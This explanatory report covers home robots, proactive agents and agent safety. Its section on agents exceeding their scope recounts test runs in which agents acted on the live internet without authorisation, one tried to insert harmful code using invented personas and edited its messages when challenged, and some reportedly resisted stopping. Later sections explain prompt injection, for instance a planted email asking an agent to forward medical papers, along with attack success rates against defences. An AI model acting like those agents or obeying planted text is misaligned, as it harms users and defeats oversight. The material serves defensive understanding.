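The examples are usually demonstrations in which a person controls the robot remotely (teleoperation), for instance with a virtual-reality headset or a second arm that the robot's arm copies. A computer records the camera images, the robot's joint positions and the operator's commands. For a typical test, *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 100 demonstrations of each of 20 tasks, such as stacking bowls, folding towels and opening a microwave.

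These recordings train a vision-language-action model, which turns images and an instruction into movements. Its builders start from a model that has already learned from pictures and text, so it can recognise a pillow before it has ever moved one. Training then adjusts the model to maximise the average, over all recordings, of

log π(a | o, c)

where o is what the robot has just observed, c is the instruction with any other context, a is the sequence of movements the operator made next, and π is the probability the model gives to that sequence. In other words, the model learns to make the operator's movements likely.

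*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent model of this kind from the company Physical Intelligence. The model receives up to four camera views and the robot's joint positions, but no touch data. It plans 50 movement commands at a time, which cover one second on most of its robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25, and the model then plans again from new images.

A robot trained by plain imitation copies clumsy operators as faithfully as skilled ones. Ai and colleagues therefore labelled each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When the robot works, they ask it for quality 5 and no mistakes. In a laundry-folding test, adding lower-quality recordings improved a model trained with these labels but could make a model trained without them worse. The labels also let the researchers train on failed attempts and on earlier models' work.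 In addition, they used videos of people doing chores.

A person can also teach π0.7 a longer chore by talking it through each step. The researchers coached it to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task they had recorded no robot demonstrations for. They then trained another model on the coach's instructions so that the model could give the instructions instead. Across five new tasks, the robot did about as well with this model as with a human coach.

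Practice in simulation is cheaper than practice on real robots, and nothing breaks. Developers can run a thousand attempts overnight, but they still have to test on real robots because simulation only approximates the contact between a hand and a cup.

Robots also have to notice their mistakes and learn how to recover from them. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* tested a robot that makes filter coffee, which takes about four minutes. After the robot failed at one of the steps with the filter, simply trying again succeeded in 14 of 100 trials. With an added component that adjusted the next movement based on the history of the failed attempt, it succeeded in 94. If a robot gets such a step right 80% of the time and notices every failure, one simple retry would raise its success rate to about 83%, and one adjusted retry to about 99%.

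### Results in unfamiliar rooms and on standard chores

Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms absent from its training data. In 14 scenarios, the robot received three to six instructions in a row for tasks such as tidying up or wiping up a spill. π0.7 followed significantly more of these instructions than the company's two previous models did. However, the score measures how many instructions the robot followed, not how many jobs it finished.

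π0.7 also folded shirts with a large two-armed robot, without any laundry recordings from that robot, and succeeded in 80% of its attempts. Ten experienced teleoperators, who had never folded shirts with that robot either, succeeded in 80.6%. The model's result is impressive, but the comparison also shows that a skilled teleoperator can fail about one time in five.

The BEHAVIOR Challenge is a yearly competition on chores in simulated homes. According to *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), the winners' paper, the 2025 edition had 50 activities with ten runs each, and the robot had twice the average time a person needed in the demonstrations. The organisers moved objects around between runs but didn't test new kinds of object or entirely new tasks. The winners earned 26% of the available credit, including credit for partly finished chores. The robot model in *Toward the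 Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* reached 58% on 50 tasks of the 2026 edition, according to its builders, though the two editions aren't strictly comparable.

| Test in 2026 | Tasks | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ai and colleagues, real robots | Tasks the model had seen in training | Often over 90% |
| Ai and colleagues, real robots | New tasks, or known tasks on a new kind of robot | 60–80% |
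| *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence*, real robot | 12 tabletop tasks in five household settings, 20 trials each | 57.9% |
| *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence*, simulation | 100 BEHAVIOR tasks, 10 runs each | 45.4% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, real humanoid robot | 5 tasks, after 100 demonstrations of each | 0% |

π0.5, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence, scored only 26.7% on the tabletop tasks, so progress has been quick. But the developers ran all these tests themselves, except those by Nguyen and colleagues. Ai and colleagues also admit that with so much training data, it is hard to know which tasks are really new to the model.

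The robot that completed 45.4% of the BEHAVIOR runs succeeded at least once on 88 of the 100 tasks. It could therefore do most of the chores, but its owner couldn't count on it to do a particular chore on a given day. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026), by the runners-up, shows that a robot can do much of a task and still often fail to finish it. On the task of turning out all the lights before bed, their robot earned 64 to 84% of the credit across three sets of results, but finished the job in only 20 to 50% of the runs.

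Nguyen and colleagues ran the broadest independent check, with 5,699 comparisons at 124 real sites, including offices, libraries and homes. In each, two models attempted the same task on the same robot, and the evaluators didn't know which was which. No model completed tasks reliably without training for them. Even with such training, the humanoid got only 13 to 23% of the way through its tasks on average, depending on the model. The ranking of the models also changed from one kind of robot to another, with an agreement score of 0.24, where 1 means identical rankings. A buyer therefore learns little about how well a model controls a humanoid from a video of it controlling an arm bolted to a table.

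The chance of failure grows with each added chore, as it does with each step of a long errand. A robot with an independent 80% chance of success at each of three chores (changing the sheet, putting the cover on the duvet and rolling up the rug) would finish the whole room about half the time. At 60% each, it would finish about one time in five.

Embodied AI reports 98% reliability for its two-armed factory machine on a cable-handling task. The figure comes from the supplier, but it is plausible because a factory can repeat one task thousands of times. A human operator runs each new job on the company's latest robot until the robot has learned it, typically within a month. A home robot would have far fewer chances to practice some tasks, such as changing the sheets in a spare room, which a household does only a few times a year.

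Care-O-bot 3 served water without having to find or grasp a cup. Robots can now pick up cups and wipe up spills in kitchens they have never seen, but households still can't get one that finishes a long chore nearly every time.

### What NEO does alone and what a teleoperator does

Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) promise in the launch announcement, *NEO Home Robot*, that from the first day NEO will open doors for guests, fetch things and turn off the lights at night. They also list folding laundry and tidying shelves among its chores. The order page, 1X's *NEO*, promises early owners only "basic autonomy", and its example of a job for a remote employee, whom 1X calls an Expert, is laundry.

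Independent reports suggest that 1X's NEO robot can do little by itself. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* estimates that any task longer than 30 seconds is probably too much for it. The Czech site SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* reports that the first owners' robots will handle only basic tasks alone, and that 1X will block them from cooking at first. OODA Loop reported in 2026 that 1X planned to deliver NEO by December but had not specified which functions would work without human help.

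The Wall Street Journal spent a day with the NEO robot at 1X's headquarters in October 2025, and according to SlashGear, a teleoperator controlled everything the robot did. SMARTmania describes an early press test in which NEO, also under human control, took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher. Since a person was making the decisions, at least part of the trouble must have come from the robot's body and the remote controls, and better AI alone wouldn't fix that part.

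These demonstrations are a year old, and 1X has been improving the software since. Its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, has said that NEO would do most tasks autonomously in 2026, though not very well at first. Crowe (2025) was sceptical in *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X’s NEO humanoid*, because he had never seen a humanoid complete a household chore from start to finish. For laundry, that means everything from emptying the pockets to putting the clothes away.

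For a chore NEO can't do, the owner books a session with an Expert and grants access by voice or phone. The Expert, who works in the United States, sees the home through the robot's cameras, which raises privacy questions. Lights on the robot's head change colour while someone is controlling it. The recorded session then serves as a demonstration that helps train NEO's own model.

Owners can steer NEO themselves from anywhere with a headset and a phone. The daughter could try to make her father's bed from her own flat if he had one of these robots, but it would take a long time.

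Teleoperation makes the robot useful before it can work alone, much as the builders of Care-O-bot 3 expected in 2013. But it is expensive for the supplier. If an Expert costs 1X $25 an hour, 20 hours of remote work would use up a month's subscription and leave nothing to pay for the robot. The plan makes sense only if the robot soon needs much less help or owners rarely ask for any. BGR reports that the Chinese company Unitree also tells customers that most tasks will need teleoperation at first.

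The father is an especially hard customer to serve. eWeek's *1X's $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026* reports that 1X wants NEO to eventually help elderly and disabled people but is still working out how. For Thursday, the daughter should ask a neighbour to make the bed and take up the rug. The agent can write to the neighbour and ask for a photograph once the work is done.

### Does an adviser need a robot's understanding?

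Once the father is home, he may ask the agent how to work his new heater or whether he can reach the bathroom safely with a walking frame. Both questions are about physical things, though the agent has no body. In *Requirements for Artificial Companions* (2010), the philosopher Aaron Sloman argued that even a software-only companion will sometimes need the vision, reasoning and planning of a helpful domestic robot, because some of the people it serves will need advice on manual tasks and on which devices to buy and how to use them.

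An adviser can repeat the heater's manual without understanding heaters. This works until the knob is missing, or the heater is behind a chair and the father can't bend down. Then the adviser has to work out what the father can see and reach, and what will happen if he turns something.

A robot can move objects skilfully while lacking the everyday knowledge that an adviser needs. In *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026), π0.5 succeeded in 19 of 20 trials when asked to move a named object, such as a cup or a computer mouse. It failed all 20 trials when the request described an object's use instead of naming it, such as the thing that controls a cursor or something to fix a broken mug with. A system that added a reasoning layer succeeded in every trial of both kinds.

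General models that read images have much of that knowledge and some of the spatial understanding. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tested OpenAI's general-purpose model as the controller of simulated and real robots. On four tasks for a simulated humanoid, the model succeeded 70.8% of the time without demonstrations and 90.8% after studying some. On real robots, it was good at grasping objects on a table, and it moved the camera to get a better view. This supports Sloman's claim that advisers and robots share many abilities, since a model that millions of people can ask for advice could also control a robot.

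The same experiments showed weaknesses that matter for advice. The model struggled to understand unfamiliar mechanisms and to work out where to position the robot's body to use them. It often couldn't tell whether a physical step had succeeded or which condition was still unmet. It also lost track of changes it had caused, such as leaving a fridge door open. Giving it ten times as many steps roughly tripled its success rate on one set of tabletop tasks, to 81.9%, but real robots risk damage if they keep trying like that. Even simple tasks took too much time and money for commercial use.

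None of these experiments tested advice to a person, so applying them to the father takes some judgement:

| What he asks, with a photograph | What the answer requires | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| "Which of these do I use to descale the kettle?" | Recognising objects and knowing what they are for | Usually good, but he should read the label |
| "Is there anything here I could trip over?" | Noticing hazards and relating them to his route | Useful as a second pair of eyes, but a photograph may hide a cable |
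| "How do I turn on this heater?" | Working out an unfamiliar mechanism | Good if the agent can find the manual for that model, doubtful otherwise |
| "Is the brake on my walking frame locked?" | Judging force and contact from a picture | Not to be trusted |

Giving advice is easier than doing the work with a robot in one respect, because the person provides the hands and the sense of touch. The agent doesn't have to feel whether the brake holds, as long as it tells the father to sit down first and then push the frame gently. Sloman was right that an adviser still needs to understand physical actions. Relying on the user fails when he can't see, feel or describe what is happening. This is quite likely for a man just out of hospital, so his daughter should test the brake herself on his first evening.

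## Deciding when to act, ask or hold back

An agent that answers the father's questions well must still decide what to do when nobody has asked it anything. Suppose a courier writes that a parcel will reach the daughter's flat on Friday, when she'll be at her father's. The agent could have the parcel sent to a collection point. She may be glad of that, but if she has already asked a neighbour to take it in, she'll have to cross town to fetch it. Acting, or offering to act, without being asked is usually called initiative.

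Iba lists anticipation and deference as separate criteria, but with the parcel the agent must choose between them. It can anticipate her needs by redirecting the parcel or defer to whatever plans she has by leaving it alone. Unless the agent learns more about what she wants, it can only do more of one by doing less of the other. If a supplier makes its agent "more proactive" without improving its knowledge of the user, the agent will also intrude more often.

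### A rule with two thresholds

In 1999 Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, derived a rule for such decisions from his work on assistants at Microsoft. It starts from p, the agent's estimate of the probability that the user wants the help. If A means that the agent acts, G means that she wants what it would do, and u is the value of an outcome to her, the expected value of acting is

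p × u(A, G) + (1 − p) × u(A, not G)

and the expected value of holding back is

p × u(not A, G) + (1 − p) × u(not A, not G)

The agent should act when the first sum is larger.

The rule is easier to use if we count minutes saved compared with holding back, which then always saves 0. Let B be the minutes that wanted help saves and C the minutes that unwanted help wastes. Acting then saves pB − (1 − p)C minutes on average, which is more than 0 when p > C / (B + C). If redirecting the parcel saves the daughter 10 minutes when she wants it and wastes 40 when she doesn't, acting is better than holding back only when p is above 80%.

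Horvitz then adds the option of asking. Suppose a question takes q minutes of her time, and the agent acts only if she says yes. Asking is worth pB − q, so it is better than holding back when p > q / B, and acting is better than asking when p > 1 − q / C. If a question takes 1 minute, the agent should hold back below 10%, ask between 10% and 97.5%, and act above 97.5%.

| Probability that she wants the help | Act | Ask first | Hold back | Best choice |
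|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −37.5 | −0.5 | 0 | Hold back |
| 50% | −15 | 4 | 0 | Ask |
| 90% | 5 | 8 | 0 | Ask |
| 99% | 9.5 | 8.9 | 0 | Act |

The figures are average minutes saved. At 90%, redirecting the parcel without asking would do more good than harm, but asking first is better still. The upper threshold is the same as the one for the daughter's train ticket because in both cases a wrong choice does 40 times as much harm as a question.

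Both thresholds depend on how much time a question takes from the user, but only the upper one depends on the harm unwanted help would do, and only the lower one on the benefit of wanted help. If the daughter is in a meeting and would lose 5 minutes to an interruption, the agent should hold back when the chance that she wants the help is 50% or less and act when it is above 87.5%. If she would lose 8 minutes or more, it should never ask. But the agent can often wait until she is free instead of acting on weaker evidence while she is busy. The parcel isn't due until Friday, so the agent can ask her at lunchtime, when a question will again take only a minute.

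The rule depends on accurate probabilities. Suppose the agent claims to be 98% sure but is right only 85% of the time. It will act, saving her 2.5 minutes per decision on average, when asking would have saved her 7.5. The rule also treats each decision separately. At a probability of 15%, a question saves her half a minute on average, so 30 such questions a day would save her a quarter of an hour. Few people would accept 30 interruptions for that. A builder therefore needs a daily limit on questions, or a penalty that rises with each one.

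### LookOut and the Paper Clip

Horvitz tried the rule in LookOut, a program that watched which e-mails a user opened and estimated whether she would want to schedule something. He trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. Depending on its estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked whether she wanted help or filled in an appointment for her to correct. When it couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week instead of guessing. If she ignored a question, an animated figure made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

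Horvitz also measured how long people looked at a message before they were ready for help with it. They took longer with longer messages, up to a point, so LookOut waited longer when a message was long. Users could set the two thresholds themselves or switch to a manual mode in which the program acted only when they clicked its icon. Horvitz reports no trial of whether LookOut saved anyone time, but the design has still been influential. Mutlu, who teaches interaction design at the University of Wisconsin, presents it to students as the foundational framework for proactive systems.

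The Paper Clip, the best-known figure of Microsoft's Office Assistant, shows what happens without such thresholds. Released in 1997, it offered help with a letter to people who typed a greeting such as "Dear". Some of them wanted help the first time, but repeated refusals are evidence that a person will refuse again. If the program knows nothing about a user at the start, a standard estimate of the chance that she will accept the next offer, after n refusals in a row, is 1 / (n + 2). After nine refusals the estimate is 9%, below the threshold for asking in the parcel example, so the program should stay quiet until she calls it or her behaviour changes.

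### When people welcome help

Timing affects how people judge help, sometimes more than the amount of help does. In *Perceptions of the Helpfulness of Unexpected Agent Assistance*, Candon, Hsu and colleagues had 186 people play a version of the arcade game Space Invaders beside a software partner. Players scored points for enemies destroyed on their own half of the screen, and nobody had told them to expect help. In one round, the partner twice left its own half unfinished to shoot the player's enemies. In the other, it helped only after clearing its own half.

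Players rated the late helper's helpfulness at 4.64 out of 7 and the early helper's at 4.23. Most of the difference came from people who met the early helper first, who rated it 3.99 and then rated the late helper 5.00 in the next round. Helpfulness ratings weren't significantly related to how many enemies the partner shot for the player, but players who found the partner annoying also tended to call it unhelpful. Whether the researchers introduced the partner as a human, a computer or an AI made no significant difference to these ratings.

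Candon and colleagues suggest that late help seemed more logical because the partner had finished its own work first. An agent might copy this by finishing the errand the daughter gave it before bringing up the parcel. But a short game can't show how people would feel about a servant after a year. The study is better evidence that ratings are a poor measure of how much an agent has helped, which is another reason for a buyer to record minutes.

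Present-day agents often guess when they should ask, as *OSWorld 2.0* showed. Acting without being asked worked better in Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft game, where a correct block gained as much as a wrong one lost. Because B equalled C, acting was better than holding back whenever the chance of being right was above 50%, compared with 80% for the parcel.

### Watching before helping

The agent can often improve its estimate by watching the user instead of asking her. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, model a user who picks a goal at the start and keeps it hidden. The user and the assistant take turns. The assistant sees the state of the world and everything she does, but not the goal, and on each turn it may also do nothing. The model consists of:

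- a set of states, and the probability of each at the start;
- a set of possible goals, and the probability of each at the start;
- the actions open to the user and to the assistant, including doing nothing;
- the probability that an action in one state leads to another state;
- a reward for each action, which depends on the state and the goal;
- the user's policy, meaning how likely she is to take each action, given the state and her goal.

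The assistant tries to maximize the total reward on average. The user's policy is fixed, whereas in an assistance game she would choose her actions with the assistant in mind. She may also be clumsy or forgetful. Her fixed policy makes the assistant's reasoning simpler, but the assistant can't expect her to give it hints.

Suppose the agent starts with a probability of 5% that the daughter wants her parcel redirected, so it holds back. Then she opens the courier's website. If she would do that 60% of the time when she wants the parcel redirected, and 5% of the time otherwise, the new probability is

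(0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 39%

Now the agent should ask. By watching for a moment it has avoided both a pointless question and a missed opportunity.

Fern and colleagues prove that finding the best policy for the assistant is PSPACE-complete in general, which means no known method stays fast as the problem grows. They therefore study a restricted version, in which the assistant offers to help with whatever the user is about to do. She accepts useful offers, and useless ones do her no harm. A simple assistant that always offers the help most likely to be useful then does nearly as well as one that knows the goal. If she behaves predictably, what she does after a wrong offer rules out goals that held at least half of the remaining probability. With 16 equally likely goals, the assistant makes at most four wrong offers on average.

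In tests, assistants based on the full model substantially reduced the work people did in two computer games. Another assistant offered shortcuts to the folder a user was looking for, and compared well with a program written specially for this. The restricted version suits folder shortcuts because users can ignore a wrong one. It doesn't suit redirecting a parcel, which affects the daughter whether or not she wanted it. An agent can therefore make suggestions much more freely than it acts, as long as the suggestions appear in a list and don't interrupt the user.

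### What the Electric Elves got wrong

Horvitz's rule assumes that the user will answer a question. The Electric Elves, a team of agents that served a research group at the University of Southern California around 2000, had to deal with users who didn't answer while other people were waiting. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe describe the system in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*. Each user had an agent called Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant, which tracked where its user was, told colleagues when he was running late, ordered lunch and could volunteer him to give a talk.

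At first, Friday learned much as the Calendar Apprentice did. It recorded a dozen facts about each decision, asked the user what he preferred and whether it could make similar decisions alone in future, and derived rules from his answers. When a rule required it to ask, it waited until the user replied, however long that took, while his colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers therefore gave users five minutes to reply, after which Friday decided by itself.

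The time limit helped, but once the Elves were running day and night they made some spectacular mistakes:

- One Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from its examples.
- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- A third postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give.

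A user's silence doesn't make the agent's guess any better. Scerri and colleagues replaced the time limit with a plan that can pass a decision back and forth. Friday might ask the user, postpone the meeting to gain time, ask again and only then decide. To compare plans, it calculates how good the decision is likely to be and subtracts what the delay costs everyone. For a plan that simply asks the user, the expected value is

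∫ P(t) × [Q(t) − W(t)] dt

where P(t) is the probability density of an answer at time t, Q(t) is the expected quality of that answer and W(t) is the cost of having waited until then. Postponing the meeting reduces W but has a cost of its own. This discourages strings of five-minute delays, because one longer delay bothers people less.

The revised Elves made thousands of such decisions over several months. The researchers, who were judging their own system as used by their own group, found the decisions consistently sensible. Some users still wanted guarantees, so the researchers let them forbid or require particular actions.

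The daughter's agent could meet the same problem with the pharmacy. Suppose the pharmacy has run out of one medicine, offers another brand and wants an answer before it closes at six, while the daughter is on a train without a signal. An agent with a five-minute limit might accept the substitute. A better agent would ask the pharmacy to keep the order open until morning and try her again when she arrives. If the pharmacy refuses, the agent should let the deadline pass and tell her at once, because she can fix a late order more easily than the wrong medicine.

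### Control and delegation

*Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) is a debate about whether software should take initiative at all. Ben Shneiderman, of the University of Maryland, wanted people to work on visible objects with quick, reversible actions, so that they would understand what the computer was doing and accept responsibility for the result. He showed a display of 4,700 young offenders' cases with odd yellow lines, which turned out to be drug arrests from one county on a single day. He argued that nobody could have programmed an agent to look for this pattern, which a person can see in a tenth of a second.

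Pattie Maes, of MIT, replied that people had too much to keep track of and would have to delegate, as they do with car repairs. She said she wouldn't repair her own engine even if it had a perfect interface. She argued that an agent differs from other software because it has information about the user's habits, acts without being asked, keeps running while the user does something else and adapts as the user's interests change.

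Maes and Shneiderman were partly talking about different users. Maes pointed out that Shneiderman's examples involved professionals with well-organised data, while hers involved untrained people on a web that changed every day. They also agreed on more than the title suggests. Maes said that users must understand what an agent does and always feel in control, and that the most successful agents were nearly invisible. Shneiderman accepted hidden adaptive methods, like those in a car engine, as long as what the user sees stays predictable.

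Maes was right that people would delegate. Shneiderman's doubts about speech and natural language now look wrong, but his point about responsibility still holds. At one of the debates, a colleague took photographs with Shneiderman's autofocus camera without knowing which part of the picture it focused on, and most came out blurred. Shneiderman blamed himself for not explaining the camera, the colleague for using it that way and perhaps the manufacturer for giving no warning. It would be just as hard to assign blame for a redirected parcel, unless the daughter and her agent had agreed beforehand on what the agent was allowed to do.

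### Setting the scope

One of Maes's own agents shows how to do this. On Kasbah, an electronic marketplace at MIT, a student could tell an agent to sell a CD, start at $12, go no lower than $9 and finish within two months. The agent could haggle only within those limits.

The daughter needs similar limits for the hospital visit, and the builder has to decide where to enforce them. An instruction in the language model's prompt, such as "don't spend more than $80", is the weakest kind of limit, since agents lose track of such constraints in long jobs. A stronger limit is for the surrounding program to check every tool call against a list of permissions before running it. The safest limits are set outside the agent, because they still hold if the agent's own software fails. For example, a calendar service can issue a key that lets the agent read appointments but not delete them, and a bank can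 issue a card with a spending limit.

Horvitz's rule explains why some actions need the daughter's approval however sure the agent is. If a wrong change to her father's medicines could lose her 4,000 minutes, and a question still takes one, the agent should ask unless it is at least 99.975% certain that the change is right. Nobody can check whether that certainty is justified, because even an agent that accurate would make only one mistake in 4,000 cases. For actions that are serious and hard to undo, a builder should therefore ignore the agent's estimate and always require approval.

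| Action | If she didn't want it | Sensible permission |
|---|---|---|
| Search for trains | Nothing lost | Act freely |
| Draft a message to the dentist | She deletes it | Act, then show her the draft |
| Buy a refundable ticket under $80 | A few minutes to cancel | Act, then report the refund deadline |
| Buy a non-refundable ticket | She loses the fare | Ask, showing the train and the price |
| Change where the pharmacy delivers | Her father may miss his medicines | Ask every time |
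| Send his discharge papers to a new recipient | Nobody can recall them | Ask every time, naming the recipient and the files |

An agent should settle the details before it asks for approval, and its request should state exactly what will happen. "May I book your trip?" doesn't specify the train, the price or the refund terms. The agent should then carry out only what the user approved. If the fare rises before it can pay, it has to ask again.

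Approvals also take time. If the agent asked about each of 20 steps in an errand that would take her half an hour, answering would take up most of the time she hoped to save. It can instead put related decisions, such as the ticket and the new dentist's appointment, into one message. She is also more likely to read the requests if there are fewer of them.

### Agents that exceeded their scope

Enforcement matters because capable agents sometimes do things that nobody authorised. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge, one of its own evaluations, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

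The test conditions were far from ordinary use. Shivam (2026) reports in *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test* that the runs took place between 25 and 28 July and covered seven models. The agents worked on a network built to imitate real systems. The institute had given them internet access to find their own tools. It had also switched off the filters that normally block misuse, to measure the agents' underlying ability.

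In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented several people to win over the project's maintainer. When someone publicly challenged this, the agent edited its earlier messages. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence that anyone was harmed, according to Scientific American. The institute also called this the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

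The behaviour varied greatly between models. Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026), which draws on a later account by Anthropic, attributes nine of the ten runs to Mythos 5. If so, Mythos 5 exceeded its scope in 21% of its runs, while the other six models together did so in one of 79.

None of these figures estimates how often a household agent will exceed its scope. The researchers had given the agents an attacker's task and removed some of the usual safeguards, and an agent that books trains has little need for harmful code. But Scientific American explains that the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, which they used for things outside the test's intended scope. A household agent could make the same kind of mistake with ordinary access. If the daughter lets it into her mailbox to look for the hospital's message, and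 that access also allows it to send mail, only the model's judgement prevents it from writing to her father's doctor in her name, so she should give it read-only access.

### Stopping on request

One of Horvitz's principles is that users should be able to end a service easily. That was simple when the service was a form on the screen, but an agent may have several jobs under way and reminders to resume them tomorrow. If the user writes "stop" and the message is only added to the text the model reads, the model has to interpret it and may stop only one of the jobs.

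A stop control should therefore act on the surrounding program. It should block new tool calls, cancel any that haven't gone out, clear the reminders and withdraw the agent's keys, including those of any helper agents it has started. These steps don't depend on the model's cooperation, which is a sensible precaution because Radar Digital reports that further tests found resistance to stopping the attack, though its brief report leaves the conditions unclear.

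Stopping at the wrong moment can also do damage. If the agent stops after cancelling the Thursday ticket but before buying one for Friday, the daughter has no ticket. The builder can reduce this risk by having the agent secure the new ticket before it cancels the old one. After a stop, the agent should list what it has completed, what it has left half done and which deadlines are approaching, so that she can decide whether to go on.

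The daughter also has to find out in time that something is wrong. The runs at the UK institute began on 25 July. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers three days later and contained the incident within about an hour. A household has no security team, so she has to rely on alerts from her bank and the railway. She should also try the stop control in the first month, halfway through a refundable booking, and check the next day that the agent hasn't carried on.

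## Resisting instructions planted by outsiders

An outsider can also push an agent beyond its scope by planting text in a page, message or file that the agent mistakes for an instruction. This is called prompt injection. Suppose the daughter asks her agent to check her mail for news from the hospital, and a stranger has sent her a message containing a hidden request to forward her father's discharge papers. If the agent takes the request for an order, it will forward the papers before she has read the message.

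This happens because the stranger's message reaches the language model in the same stream of text as her request. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains that the model only predicts the next token and doesn't inherently distinguish data from instructions. A label marking which words came from the user is just more text. The model may have learned to respect the label, but nothing forces it to.

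Databases once had a similar flaw. A visitor could type a command into a field on a web page, and the database behind the page would run it. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the visitor's entry separately, so that the database never treats the entry as a command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) points out that this works because database commands have a strict grammar. Ordinary language has no such grammar, so nobody can separate orders from data inside the model in the same way.

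### Why a personal servant is badly exposed

Planted text can do little harm to a program that only summarises public web pages, but a servant agent also holds private data and can send messages or money. A single planted text can make it find something valuable and send it to an outsider. The agent can't avoid reading what strangers write, because its work involves mail, reviews and pharmacy websites. If it stores a planted sentence as a note about its user, that sentence can still affect what it does months after she deleted the original message.

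Vague requests tend to make this worse. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, sorted requests by how much they leave to outside text. On GPT-4o-mini without any defence, attacks succeeded 43.3% of the time when the user specified the action and all its details. The rate rose to 63.9% when the agent had to look up a detail, such as the amount on a bill, and to 87.5% when the user left the action itself to the text, as in "do everything on my to-do list". Only four tasks were of this last kind. The pattern also didn't appear in a second set of everyday errands, where attacks succeeded more than 66% of the time however precise the request was.

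The daughter should still give the agent specific instructions like "pay the pharmacy $43" rather than vague ones like "deal with my mail". Having the agent ask her about the details doesn't fully solve the problem. Ma and colleagues cite a study in which agents became much more susceptible to planted text while trying to clear up an ambiguity.

### AgentDojo and attackers who adapt

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test that later studies still use. It has 97 tasks in simulated mail, chat, travel and banking accounts. Pairing these tasks with attackers' goals gives 629 security cases. After each run, a program checks the accounts to see whether the user or the attacker got what they wanted.

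The best models of 2024 solved fewer than 66% of the tasks even without an attack. Attacks succeeded against the best agents in fewer than 25% of cases, and in 8% when a second program checked for planted text. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, perhaps because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task as well as the user's.

Debenedetti and colleagues wanted others to add new attacks to their benchmark, but many researchers tested their defences only against the attack texts that came with it. A real attacker can see that one text has failed and write another. Narisetty and colleagues describe a study in which Nasr and colleagues let attackers adapt to twelve published defences. The original papers had reported attack success near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks beat most of the twelve more than 90% of the time.

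Those attackers knew the defence and had ample resources. Ma and colleagues tested a much weaker attacker that doesn't know which defence the agent uses. A language model rewrites the planted text six times and learns only how often each version worked. The results on GPT-4o-mini were as follows:

| Defence | What it does | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Deletes sentences that look like planted instructions | 0% | 28.0% |
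| ProtectAI | The same, with a different detector | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Has a language model remove planted instructions | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | Plans the permitted steps in advance and checks for conflicts with the request | 2.6% | 6.4% |

Newer models resist attacks better on their own. The fixed attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so any defence would look effective on it. A buyer who sees a claim of "0% attack success" should ask whether the attackers could adapt and how the same model did without the defence.

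### Training the model to ignore planted text

Suppliers train their models against an automated attacker that plants instructions in web pages and tool results, and they reward the model for continuing with the user's task. This training doesn't require the user to approve anything extra, but a model that becomes too suspicious could ignore a genuine request from a hospital.

OpenAI tests its models with an automated attacker called GPT-Red. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that 3.77% of GPT-Red's attacks through outside content succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the rate fell to 0.21% with Astra. But OpenAI also used GPT-Red in training, so Astra may do worse against attackers with a different style.

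Attackers succeed much more often when they can try repeatedly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Anthropic's figures from tests by the security firm Gray Swan, in which a single strong attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, at least one of the hundred would have succeeded 99% of the time. Some targets evidently resisted almost everything while others failed quickly, much as an agent may fail consistently on a few errands.

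By July 2026 the same supplier had done much better. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reports that on a Gray Swan benchmark, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 0.2% of single attempts and 2.0% of series of 15 attempts. Over 15 attempts, they succeeded 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol, so the choice of model can change the risk tenfold. The comparison predates GPT-6 Astra.

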